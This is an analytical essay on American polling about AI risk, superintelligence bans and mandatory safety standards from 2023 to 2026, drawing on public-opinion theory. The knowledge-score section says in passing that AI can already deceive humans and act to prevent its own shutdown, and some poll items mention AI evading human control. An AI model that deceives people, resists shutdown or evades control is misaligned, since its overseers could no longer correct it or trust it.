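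V. O. Key, in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), wrote about latent opinion, meaning a view that people don't press now but would hold and act on if events or campaigns prompted them to. Suppose a congressman is voting on an obscure change to pensions. Nobody is watching him, but he can imagine the advertisement his next opponent would make about it, so he votes as if people were watching. If opinion on AI is like this, the public would turn on politicians after a disaster, and a prudent politician would act before one. But latent opinion is hard to prove until something prompts people to act on it, and it may take a form that campaigners didn't expect. After an accident, people might demand compensation or the resignation of a chief executive, and show no interest in a pause.

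Philip Converse was less hopeful about what pollsters measure. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides between interviews, in both directions and for no obvious reason. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views on the question and that the rest were answering more or less at random. He used the term "nonattitudes" for answers made up on the spot by people who had no view before being asked.

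A little arithmetic shows how to look for them. Suppose a share *s* of people have firm views, and everyone else tosses a coin between "agree" and "disagree". If a pollster asks everyone twice, the share who give the same answer both times is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

because half of the coin-tossers repeat themselves by luck. If 60% of people repeat their answer, *s* is only 20%. The totals wouldn't reveal this, since coin-tossers split about evenly each time, and a newspaper could report the same result for years. To detect nonattitudes, a pollster has to go back to the same people.

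Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse was blaming people for the faults of his questions. Someone with a steady view may well answer a vague question differently on different days. The objection applies to survey questions about AI, where respondents have to decide whether "AI" means a chatbot, a weapon or a machine that doesn't yet exist.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) falls somewhere between Key and Converse. Zaller thinks that most people hold a number of considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind first. A woman might have seen a film about killer robots, use a chatbot to write to her landlord, and have a brother whose firm is replacing staff with software. She'll think of the robots if a pollster has just read her a sentence about extinction, but she may sound quite cheerful if the previous question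 was about medical research. Her answers are sincere, but she has no single opinion for the poll to measure. Zaller therefore expects large framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by the wording or the alternatives offered when the subject stays the same.

Robert Dahl raised a different problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He assumed that people do have preferences, and asked what a democracy should do when some hold them much more strongly than others. If, out of 100 people, 60 mildly prefer slower AI development, 10 desperately want it to go faster and 30 don't care, majority rule favours the 60. Someone who counted strength of feeling might side with the 10, but Dahl saw no reliable way to compare one person's intensity with another's and doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem. AI has intense minorities on both sides, since the investors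 who would lose money from a halt care as much as the campaigners who fear extinction. The campaigners' position is odder because they are a small, intense group claiming that a large, lukewarm one agrees with them.

These accounts lead to different expectations about what pollsters would find if they looked harder.

| If the majority consists of | The same people, asked again | An open question about the country's problems | A question that attaches a cost |
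|---|---|---|---|
| Latent opinion (Key) | Mostly give the same answer | Few mention AI until something happens, then many do | Most still support action, especially after an event |
| Nonattitudes (Converse) | Often switch sides at random | Few mention AI, whatever happens | Answers drift towards an even split |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller) | Switch when the news or the wording changes | Mentions rise and fall with news coverage | Answers depend on which cost the pollster names |
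| Mild preferences (Dahl) | Give the same answer | Few choose AI, even from a list that includes it | Many drop their support at a modest price |

### What the polls can tell apart

In April 2023 polling, people who expected AI to do more harm than good, who worried more about it or who thought extinction more likely were also more inclined to support a pause on some AI research. Random answers wouldn't correlate like this, so not everyone was guessing. Some of the pattern may reflect a general liking or dislike of technology, but even a vague attitude like that is different from guessing.

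The size of the majority in June supports the same conclusion. If people without a view split evenly, the 33-point lead for agreement would have to come from people who had a view. People without a view may not split evenly, though, because survey respondents have a well-known tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Rethink Priorities varied the order of the possible answers, but that doesn't correct for this tendency. A better check would be to show half the sample the opposite statement, that the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority, and see how many people agreed.

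Wording affected answers to some questions moderately and others greatly. The polling firm YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause. Rethink Priorities' April poll mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with a pause, and found 51% support, still twice the opposition. But Monmouth University found earlier in 2023 that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had offered fewer possible answers. A gap of 39 points in a few months is much easier to explain if Zaller is right than if people had settled expectations about AI.

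Much the same thing happened in 2026. In June the nonpartisan Pew Research Center found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9% more excited than concerned. Yet in April the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) had found 45% calling AI more of an opportunity and 38% more of a threat. A campaigner could accurately quote the first poll and an AI company the second. Part of the difference is that Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, which 37% did, while Echelon Insights offered people with mixed feelings only "unsure".

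Pew's question is especially useful because Pew has repeated it. In 2021 only 37% were more concerned than excited. That share rose 15 points over five years, which random answers would not produce, so something has changed in what Americans think or in what comes to mind when someone mentions AI. The result is consistent with both Key's and Zaller's accounts. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could help to settle the matter by reporting how many of the same people changed their answer, and in which direction. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and noted a lack of good tracking studies. They also warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

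Change Research's question about falling behind China is the most useful evidence on whether voters would accept the drawbacks of regulation. If they had supported regulation without conviction, their support should have shrunk towards an even split once the question named a drawback, but most still preferred stricter rules. A question about a personal drawback, such as paying more for a phone or waiting longer for a new medicine, would be a harder test.

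Zaller's account fits these results best of the four. Americans do lean towards caution about AI, more so since 2021, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on what the pollster has just prompted them to think about. Converse's account is more convincing on narrow questions that few people had considered, such as the percentage chance of extinction by 2100.

### Where AI ranked in 2026

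Measures of priority look much worse for the campaigners. For its July 2026 survey, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup's staff sort the answers into categories. There is no category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% in every month from January to July except April, when it was 1%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running record of the answers, lists it at 1% in August and September. In a sample of 1,200, 1% is 12 people, so half a dozen respondents could account for all of this movement. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living.

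The category is a crude measure of concern about AI. It could include someone who thinks children spend too long on their phones, and exclude someone who fears losing his job to AI, because Gallup might file that answer under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment in September, so even if all of those answers were about AI, the total would be about 2%.

Neither campaigners nor critics can use Pew's list of national problems to show where AI ranks, because Pew didn't ask about AI. The questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) published lists 13 problems, most of which Pew has asked about for years. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports the results from a survey of 5,103 adults in late April. The role of money in politics ranked highest, with 74% calling it a very big problem, and unemployment and domestic terrorism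 ranked lowest, at 36% each.

The news outlet Puck (2026) did include AI when it asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% of voters and the first or second choice of 3%, compared with 27% and 46% for the cost of living. The table compares the three surveys, all from April 2026.

| Problem | Pew: "a very big problem" | Gallup: named as most important | Puck: first choice from a list |
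|---|---|---|---|
| Health care (Pew: its affordability) | 73% | 3% | 5% |
| Inflation or the cost of living | 66% | 11% | 27% |
| Drug addiction or abuse | 55% | under 0.5% | 1% |
| Climate change (Gallup and Puck: with the environment) | 39% | 1% | 2% |
| Immigration (Pew: illegal immigration) | 38% | 11% | 8% |
| AI (Gallup: computers and technology) | not asked | 1% | 1% |

### Why open and closed questions disagree

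More than half of Americans told Pew that drug addiction was a very big problem, but almost none named it as the most important problem when Gallup asked that same month. Both results can be right, because Pew's respondents, like AP-NORC's, could rate every item highly, whereas Gallup's had to think of an answer themselves, and most gave only one.

Lists also remind people of things. In an experiment published in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. About 2% named one of four problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. They read those four to another group, who were free to name something else, and 60% picked one of the four. People had taken the list as a guide to what sort of answer the interviewer wanted, rather than suddenly becoming worried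 about schools.

Forgetfulness can't explain the low figure for AI, though. Puck's respondents chose something else even though AI was among their options, which is what Dahl's lukewarm majority would do. Neither Gallup nor Puck can show how many people would call AI a very big problem if Pew added it to the list. The figure could be 20% or 55%, as with drug addiction. Campaigners should want to know, since a high figure would let them say that the public takes AI seriously without pretending that AI is its top concern.

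In the table, fewer people called illegal immigration a very big problem than said so of drug addiction, but immigration ranked far higher in Gallup's question. 60% of Republicans rated illegal immigration a very big problem, compared with 17% of Democrats. An issue rises in Gallup's ranking when some group cares about it more than anything else, even if most of the country doesn't. Many people worry about drug addiction, but it has no such group. AI may be in the same position as drug addiction, with too few campaigners to show up in a national sample.

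Politicians seem to have noticed that AI is a low priority for voters. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation. Latent opinion in Key's sense works through what politicians expect, so this result is discouraging for anyone who relies on it. Still, the staff were predicting what voters would care about that November, and might have answered differently about the months after a disaster.

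### Leaving it to others

An AI company's lobbyist could argue from these figures that legislators can disregard the worry most people express when pollsters ask, because only one voter in a hundred ranks AI as the top issue.

By this argument, a legislator could also ignore drug addiction, which scored even lower with Gallup in April, and nearly everything else a government does. People can care about an issue and still leave it to others. A woman may board a plane without thinking about its maintenance because she assumes that inspectors have checked the engines, but she would be furious to learn that they hadn't. The 2023 statement was about a *global* priority, which is a job for governments, whereas the question about worry concerned the respondents' own daily lives. Someone could sincerely agree that governments should deal with the risk and still spend more time worrying about the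 rent.

This reply shows that people can give an issue low priority without being indifferent to it, but it doesn't show that the people who agreed in 2023 had left the matter to others. A person who had never thought about AI before the survey and forgot about it afterwards would have given the same answers. A pollster could tell these two kinds of respondent apart by asking whether they would mind if the government did nothing about AI, and who they think is dealing with it now. The second question matters because the woman on the plane is right about the inspectors. If people are calm about AI because they imagine a similar inspectorate for the most advanced systems, they are guessing about the law. Telling them what the law requires would be a fair way to find out how much they care.

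The reply also helps campaigners less than they might like. People who leave an issue to others are presumably leaving it to officials or experts, and most of them have never heard of the Center for AI Safety. They also haven't said what they would give up to address the risk. Campaigners can say that most Americans agreed in 2023 that the risk deserved priority, but not that they wanted it dealt with before their medical bills, and the evidence in 2026 is strongly against that second claim.

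How much this matters depends on what a legislator is deciding. A senator choosing whether to spend the spring on AI or on the price of health care can see from these polls which one most voters would pick. If an AI bill has already reached the floor, she needs to know whether voters support it, and she can't learn that from the number who put AI first.

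## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and its poll

Finding out whether voters support a particular restriction on AI requires asking them about that restriction. The Future of Life Institute came close to doing this in autumn 2025, when it released a call to prohibit superintelligence together with a poll on the subject. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October.

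The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is also "strong public buy-in". Scientific consensus therefore wouldn't be enough to lift the prohibition if the public still objected.

The unusual mix of early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, several evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. They didn't all describe the sentence in the same way. In the press release, which Hardin wrote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate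 safety measures. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban it". Russell's description also leaves out the need for public support, without which the prohibition would stay in place however good the safety measures were.

### What respondents read before they answered

Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), it selected all of them at random, but a random sample from a panel is only as representative as the panel. The firm gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which apparently doesn't account for weighting, so the true margin is probably wider.

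Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals on a wide range of tasks, and later one of "superhuman AI". Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", including inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI systems. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

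The poll's description of superintelligence is reasonably fair and closely matches the Statement's. The press release sets a lower bar, "most cognitive tasks", so a law based on that wording would take effect sooner. Without a description, many people would have answered about chatbots, but with one, some respondents were judging a technology they had only just heard of.

Bryson Gillette then asked them to rate reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. A few may have considered the risk too remote to count. Others probably misread the question and marked "bad" because extinction is bad, in which case the results understate their concern.

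The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power were the top reasons for opposing superhuman AI. But all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so the ranking means very little. Respondents seem to have endorsed whichever risk they were shown.

### The 64% and the 5%

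The institute's main result is that 64% of adults want nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until there is proof that people can control it safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the two parts. 30% chose "never", and 34% would allow development only after confirmation that people can control the technology and make it safe. (Transformer discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher.)

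Adding the two groups together is fair if the question is whether anyone should build superhuman AI now, since both would say no. But they disagree about what should happen later, and the press release attributes to all 64% the view that superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". The 30% chose "never" over a similar option. The 34% wanted confirmation, but the option as Bryson Gillette describes it doesn't specify that scientists would provide it.

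On superhuman AI, 16% of adults were what Bryson Gillette calls "bought in", meaning that they wanted companies to develop it either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", which leaves roughly 11% for normal business processes. Another 16% were "ambiguous", and about 4% took no position. The institute presents the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo. It can argue that "as quickly as possible" accurately describes what AI companies do, since they openly describe themselves as racing. But a respondent content with how companies were developing AI could just as easily have picked "normal business processes", so 16% would be a fairer figure for people happy to let the companies carry on.

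Tegmark went further and told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, so his 95% includes people who wanted business as usual, had mixed views or gave no view. He did not need to inflate the poll's clear majority of 64%.

The 64% combines two answers, neither of which mentions a law. A separate question came closer, and coincidentally 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But respondents to that question could support more than one approach, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both that and a pause. The two are compatible if the pause comes first. It is harder to explain why regulating AI "like software", which governments mostly regulate lightly, got at least as much support as a pause. Among people who work in AI or machine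 learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development had the most support, so some of them must have supported both. Because respondents could approve of every approach, their answers don't show which one they would choose. Polls in which people must choose between a ban and regulation are a better test.

Three days before the launch, the institute published its own summary of the poll, in which it found "a clear mandate" to "advance cautiously and responsibly". That describes the 73% well, but it is milder than the prohibition the Statement calls for.

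### Do people who know more want more caution?

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which things AI could already do. It classed 24% as high scorers, 61% as moderate and 15% as low. The high scorers were much more cautious.

| Position on superhuman AI | All adults | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or only once confirmed safe | 64% | 72% | 64% | 49% |
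| Ambiguous | 16% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | 13% | 15% | 23% |

This suggests that the campaigners' majority would grow as people learned more, but the score is flawed. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those answers are correct, but they are also reasons to fear AI. Someone who believes the worst about machines would earn these points without knowing anything about AI, and would also be cautious about superhuman AI.

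By other measures, the people who wanted development to go ahead were better informed. More of them rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and more used it every day. More than a quarter of the cautious group had never used an AI tool. People may overrate their own expertise, and those who work in the industry have an interest in its growth. But a campaigner who tells legislators that informed people want more caution should add that this depends on how knowledge is measured.

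### Bourdieu's objections

In a 1972 lecture called "Public Opinion Does Not Exist", the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that pollsters wrongly assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that everyone agrees on which questions are worth asking. He accepted that people have views, but denied that adding up their answers to somebody else's question produces a real "public opinion" that a politician can claim to have on his side.

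**Everyone has an opinion.** Bourdieu complained that French pollsters left people who didn't answer out of their percentages, which hid the fact that women and people with little schooling were more likely to decline political questions. In Bryson Gillette's poll, only about 4% took no position on superhuman AI. That is suspiciously few, given that only about half of respondents had thought at all often about AI's long-term effects. Some of the others presumably had no real opinion and picked an answer to be helpful.

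Blind choices can't have created the majority, however, because the cautious group and the group in favour each consist of two options and should attract such choices about equally often. Even the low scorers preferred caution by 49% to 23%. The habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer proposes can't explain the result either, because respondents were choosing between positions. So although Bourdieu's objection is a good reason to doubt that 96% of Americans had a view on superhuman AI, it gives little reason to doubt that those with a view leaned towards caution.

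**All opinions weigh the same.** Bourdieu's objection to this assumption was mainly about power, though it can be mistaken for snobbery about uneducated people. Outside a survey, opinions have force when organised people with money or position hold them, and a percentage hides this by counting everyone once. In the poll, those who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead were disproportionately young and male, and 22% of them worked in technology. The cautious majority was older and more female. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot counts as much in the 64% as an engineer building the next model, but only the engineer affects what gets built. Respondents seem to have understood this, since 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway.

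This is right as a warning against treating 64% as a forecast, but much weaker as an objection to the campaigners, who are complaining about the same inequality. Elections also count everyone once, and hardly anybody thinks powerful people's votes should count for more.

Bourdieu's most damaging objection here is to the assumption that everyone agrees the question is worth asking. He noticed that French pollsters had asked little about education until the student revolt of May 1968 made it a problem for politicians, and then asked about it constantly. The questions reflected what politicians needed to know. In 2025 an advocacy group needed to know whether Americans would accept superhuman AI. Existential risk came last among Americans' concerns in Seismic's research, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that job losses and damage to human relationships ranked above it. Neither of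 these was among the six risks of superhuman AI that the pollster, Bryson Gillette, listed, although mass unemployment was on its list for expert-level AI. A truck driver who opposed superhuman AI because he feared for his job couldn't use the list of superhuman AI risks to explain why.

The institute can reasonably reply that it didn't invent the subject. Companies had announced that they intended to build superhuman AI, and the description shown to respondents named two of them, Meta and OpenAI. Such plans can justify asking the public about them even if most people haven't noticed them, but they don't entitle the institute to present the answers as a demand that the public was already making.

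### A public with no other voice

If legislators accepted Bourdieu's critique in full and ignored the poll, they would still hear from AI companies, investors and the institute itself, which can all pay lobbyists, but not from the pensioner. The United States has no national referendums, and voters in 2024 couldn't choose between a party that favoured superintelligence and one that opposed it, so people's opinion plays no part in a decision like this unless someone polls them.

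The American political scientist Sidney Verba argued in the 1990s that people who write to politicians, give money and join groups are richer and better educated than average, so a legislator who listens only to them gets a distorted picture of public opinion. A good random sample gives everyone the same chance of being heard, including people who would never write a letter. Verba valued polls mainly for this equal counting, which Bourdieu had considered a mistake.

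Verba's argument is a convincing defence of polling, but polls give people only a limited voice. Respondents can answer, but they can't change the subject, bargain or object to what someone later makes of their answers. The person who writes up the results therefore has a duty to report those answers plainly, even if that makes for dull reading. Legislators who read "30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation" learn what the respondents chose, while those who read "95% of Americans don't want a race" mostly learn Tegmark's interpretation.

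### What a signature adds

More than 15,000 people had also signed the Statement by the evening of the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. In July 2026 the Statement's website listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by Ekō, an online campaigning organisation. But the Future of Life Institute's main website had listed 134,015 since at least February. One total may include signatures that the other leaves out. For late 2026, "more than 71,000" is the safest description. The institute filters out spam and duplicates and checks email addresses, so most of the names probably belong to real people.

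A signature is better evidence of consent than a poll answer in one important respect. The signer sees a text, decides she agrees with it and adds her name. Bryson Gillette's respondents finished answering 17 days before the launch, and nobody asked them to endorse the Statement. A campaigner can correctly say that the signers support this prohibition on these conditions. By Saward's test of legitimacy, the signers have intentionally and voluntarily accepted something.

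The signatories agreed to a sentence, though, without choosing anyone to speak for them. If Congress offered compulsory safety testing instead of a prohibition, Russell might well be pleased, since he described the Statement as a demand for safety measures. But someone who signed because she thinks superintelligence is an insult to God might be furious.

Signers also can't authorise anyone to speak for people who didn't sign. If the poll is right, about 170 million American adults oppose building superhuman AI now. There is fewer than one signer for every thousand of them, and signers may live anywhere in the world. The famous names don't change this. Mary Robinson, another signatory, had a mandate from Irish voters as their president, but it ended in 1997 and had nothing to do with AI. The famous signatures are evidence that opposition crosses party lines. This is close to the Statement's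 declared purpose of making it widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

Some campaigners hope that enough signatures will eventually amount to authorisation. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) says that a million would provide "a powerful public mandate". People who sign that petition agree to two sentences about human dignity, work and holding AI companies accountable, neither of which mentions superintelligence. But the button beneath them is labelled "Sign The Declaration", and the declaration, printed in full on another page, includes a prohibition on superintelligence with the Statement's two conditions. A musician worried about her royalties could sign without learning that she had endorsed this. A million signatures collected in this way would be weaker evidence of support for a prohibition than the 71,390.

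Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video creators, handles authorisation better. It uses each signer's postcode to send the signature to their representative, who already has a mandate from the district and can write back to ask what the signer meant. The signers aren't a cross-section of the district, but nobody needs to claim that they are.

### Handing the decision back

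The institute demanded a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". By including the second condition, it conceded that safety isn't the only thing at stake. People might reasonably refuse even a perfectly controllable superintelligence because it would take their jobs or give its owners too much power. The condition would let them refuse, which is more than the AI companies have offered. But if scientists reached a consensus and the public agreed, the institute would have to drop its demand or go back on its own text, even if its staff were still frightened.

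Nobody has defined "strong", "public" or "buy-in". A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Ghana, so the public could include them, but the institute has so far polled only Americans. The threshold for "strong" is just as unclear, though the institute's summary of the poll calls 64% "a strong consensus". If scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, the 34% who had asked for confirmation might join the 16% already in favour. If the 16% with ambiguous views also went along, 66% would accept development. By the institute's own standard that might count as strong buy-in, even though the 30% who said "never" would still be opposed. That majority might not form, because people would have to believe the confirmation, and one adult in five told Bryson Gillette that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

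The clause is also lopsided, because the Statement requires public approval to lift the prohibition but not to impose it. In a democracy, elected legislators would presumably have to pass the prohibition, which gives the public some say. Once it was in force, however, people who didn't care either way would in effect count towards keeping it. The institute can defend this by pointing out that a delay can end, whereas the release of an uncontrollable superintelligence might be permanent. But a delay might also do permanent harm to people with diseases that a superintelligence could cure.

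The Future of Life Institute announced that it could spend up to $8 million rallying Americans behind AI regulation, beginning in five states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). It is entitled to do so, as AI companies are entitled to campaign on the other side. But an organisation trying to move public opinion shouldn't also decide whether the public has bought in. For the clause to return the decision to the public, someone independent would have to set the question, the population and the threshold before either side knew the result.

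## Ban or safety standards: two polls on legislation in 2026

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they would rather ban more powerful AI or set rules for it, a question the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll had left open. The poll used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated options instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one.

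The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between three approaches to AI, two at a time. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and totals for every question. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no extra rules, and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails that stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Under a "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved they would be safe.

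| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |

### The option that beats both others

Mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation, overall and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. That makes them the Condorcet winner, voting theorists' term for an option that would beat each of its rivals in a straight majority vote. There isn't always one, because majorities can prefer standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and no regulation to standards, even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

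A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of only a few voters. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 45 want a ban most, 40 want no regulation most, and all 85 of them rank standards second. Standards would beat the ban by 55 to 45 and no regulation by 60 to 40, although only 15 voters like them best. Support for standards was stronger than this in the June poll. If everyone answered all three questions, as the toplines imply, at least 44% chose standards over both alternatives, and at most 21% could have preferred the ban to both of its rivals.

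If members of Congress voted as these respondents did, safety standards would win regardless of the order of the votes. Standards could lose only if they never came to a vote. If congressional leaders kept them off the floor but allowed a vote on the ban, the ban would pass easily.

However, standards were only the most popular of the three options that the institute wrote, and "no regulation" was an unpopular alternative. Respondents preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These leads are large, but far smaller than the 70 points by which standards beat no regulation. The institute didn't ask respondents to choose between the ban and voluntary review, which was closer than no regulation to what the federal government was doing in June, when it was working with companies to test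 their models. The ban might have beaten voluntary review too, but probably by a smaller margin.

### Two headlines from one sample

In one poll, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, and in the other only 21% did, so a campaigner for a halt and an industry lobbyist can each cite a genuine figure.

The first headline leaves out that the only alternative was no regulation. When respondents could choose safety standards instead, support for the ban fell by 42 points, so at least two-thirds of the people who had chosen it no longer did. Support fell most among Democrats, from 73% to 26%. To its credit, the AI Policy Institute doesn't present the 63% as a demand for prohibition. Its summary concludes that "what voters decline is the unregulated option".

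The 21% headline leaves out what the other voters wanted. Two-thirds of the sample chose mandatory standards, and leaving the companies alone wasn't one of the two options. The 78% to 8% result refutes any suggestion by the lobbyist that voters who turned down a ban are content with the industry as it is.

The change from 63% to 21% is a large framing effect, since the institute described the ban in almost the same words both times. But it doesn't show that voters changed their minds. Many respondents could have ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, and answered all three questions accordingly, choosing the ban only when standards weren't an option.

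### What counted as a ban

The ban on systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would have stopped the next routine upgrade to any leading chatbot as well as superintelligence, which may have reduced support for it. It would have lasted only until research proved the new systems safe. Many campaigners would call that a pause, but the institute headed the option "Ban", which suggests something permanent. The institute could have measured the heading's effect by showing half the sample the same text under the heading "Pause".

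The poll described standards generously, telling respondents that models "would have to incorporate guardrails" against evading human control. Respondents could easily assume that such guardrails exist, which supporters of a ban mostly deny. The AI Policy Institute's report summarises the case made by proponents of regulation, including their argument that keeping AI under human control is still "an unsolved problem". Someone who expects the guardrails to work has little reason to want a ban. But if nobody can build them, a government that strictly enforced the standard would have to stop the most advanced models anyway, and the two policies would have much the same effect. The poll can't show what the 66% would want in that case.

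The institute also says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The published wording of the three pairings describes each policy but includes no arguments, such as that standards might slow medical research or that a ban might let China catch up. Some other questions did give both sides, and majorities still favoured oversight: 71% supported compulsory safety tests before release, 65% a formal safety review and 59% government testing for national security risks. These policies are milder than a ban, so the results are little evidence of how much support a ban would have received if respondents had also read the arguments against it.

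Question order may also have mattered. If the institute asked its questions in numbered order, respondents read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control before they reached the pairings. That could have raised support for any restriction, but it hardly explains why so many preferred standards to a ban.

### The 82% who would wait for proof of control

In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate that they can control them. This resembles a conditional ban, and it got almost four times as much support as the ban did when respondents chose between a ban and safety standards.

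At least 48% of respondents must have both agreed with this statement and chosen standards over a ban. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because a person can want companies to keep improving today's models under strict rules but stop before they build something smarter than people. Respondents could also agree with the statement without taking a position on the law, since "should not" can express disapproval, whereas the ban would have made building the systems illegal.

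The format of the question probably inflated the 82%. That is the share who agreed with one of three agree-or-disagree statements, and the other two got 84% and 86%. One statement was about a halt before smarter-than-human AI, another about action by Congress, and the third about a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Similar results for such different proposals suggest agreement bias, since some respondents will agree with any statement. The statement about Congress was also loaded, because it asserted "a serious risk of losing control" and respondents had to give one answer on both the risk and the remedy.

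A simple model shows how much agreement bias could matter. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with any statement they read, and a share *p* of everyone else agrees because they have considered it. The total who agree is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

If 20% of respondents agree with any statement they are given, a total of 82% means that about 78% of the others agreed on the merits. That figure would fall to 50% only if 64% of respondents agreed with any statement, which is hard to believe. Agreement bias can therefore explain some of the gap between 82% and the lower figures elsewhere in the survey, but it probably didn't create the majority.

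Reading out arguments from both sides is one way to reduce the problem. The University of Maryland did this in August 2025 with a proposed treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% of Americans found the arguments against the treaty convincing, compared with between 74% and 81% for the arguments in favour. At least a third must have found arguments on both sides convincing, which suggests that people agree readily. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty, so a ban can evidently keep a large majority after people hear objections. However, it is easier to win support for banning these weapons than for banning the next version of a chatbot.

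### A sponsor with a view of its own

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". Mandatory standards are a form of oversight, so the result suits the institute, which is unlikely to have worded the standards option to make it unpopular. Publishing the full wording is a partial safeguard, because critics can see how attractive that option sounds.

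The institute recruited its sample from people who volunteer for online surveys. It reports that it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, but YouGov also relies on volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better check. It surveyed 1,320 adults on a probability-based panel in June and July, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The institute's volunteers were therefore probably not unusual in wanting more regulation, but the Annenberg result doesn't test their preference for standards over a ban.

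People who tell pollsters they support a particular AI bill may mainly want some kind of regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. The researchers showed respondents pairs of invented proposals and varied the features to measure how much each one mattered. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, but people rated even the less popular designs above the middle of the scale. The proposals concerned workplaces, policing and warfare rather than superintelligence, but the finding probably carries over.

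### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

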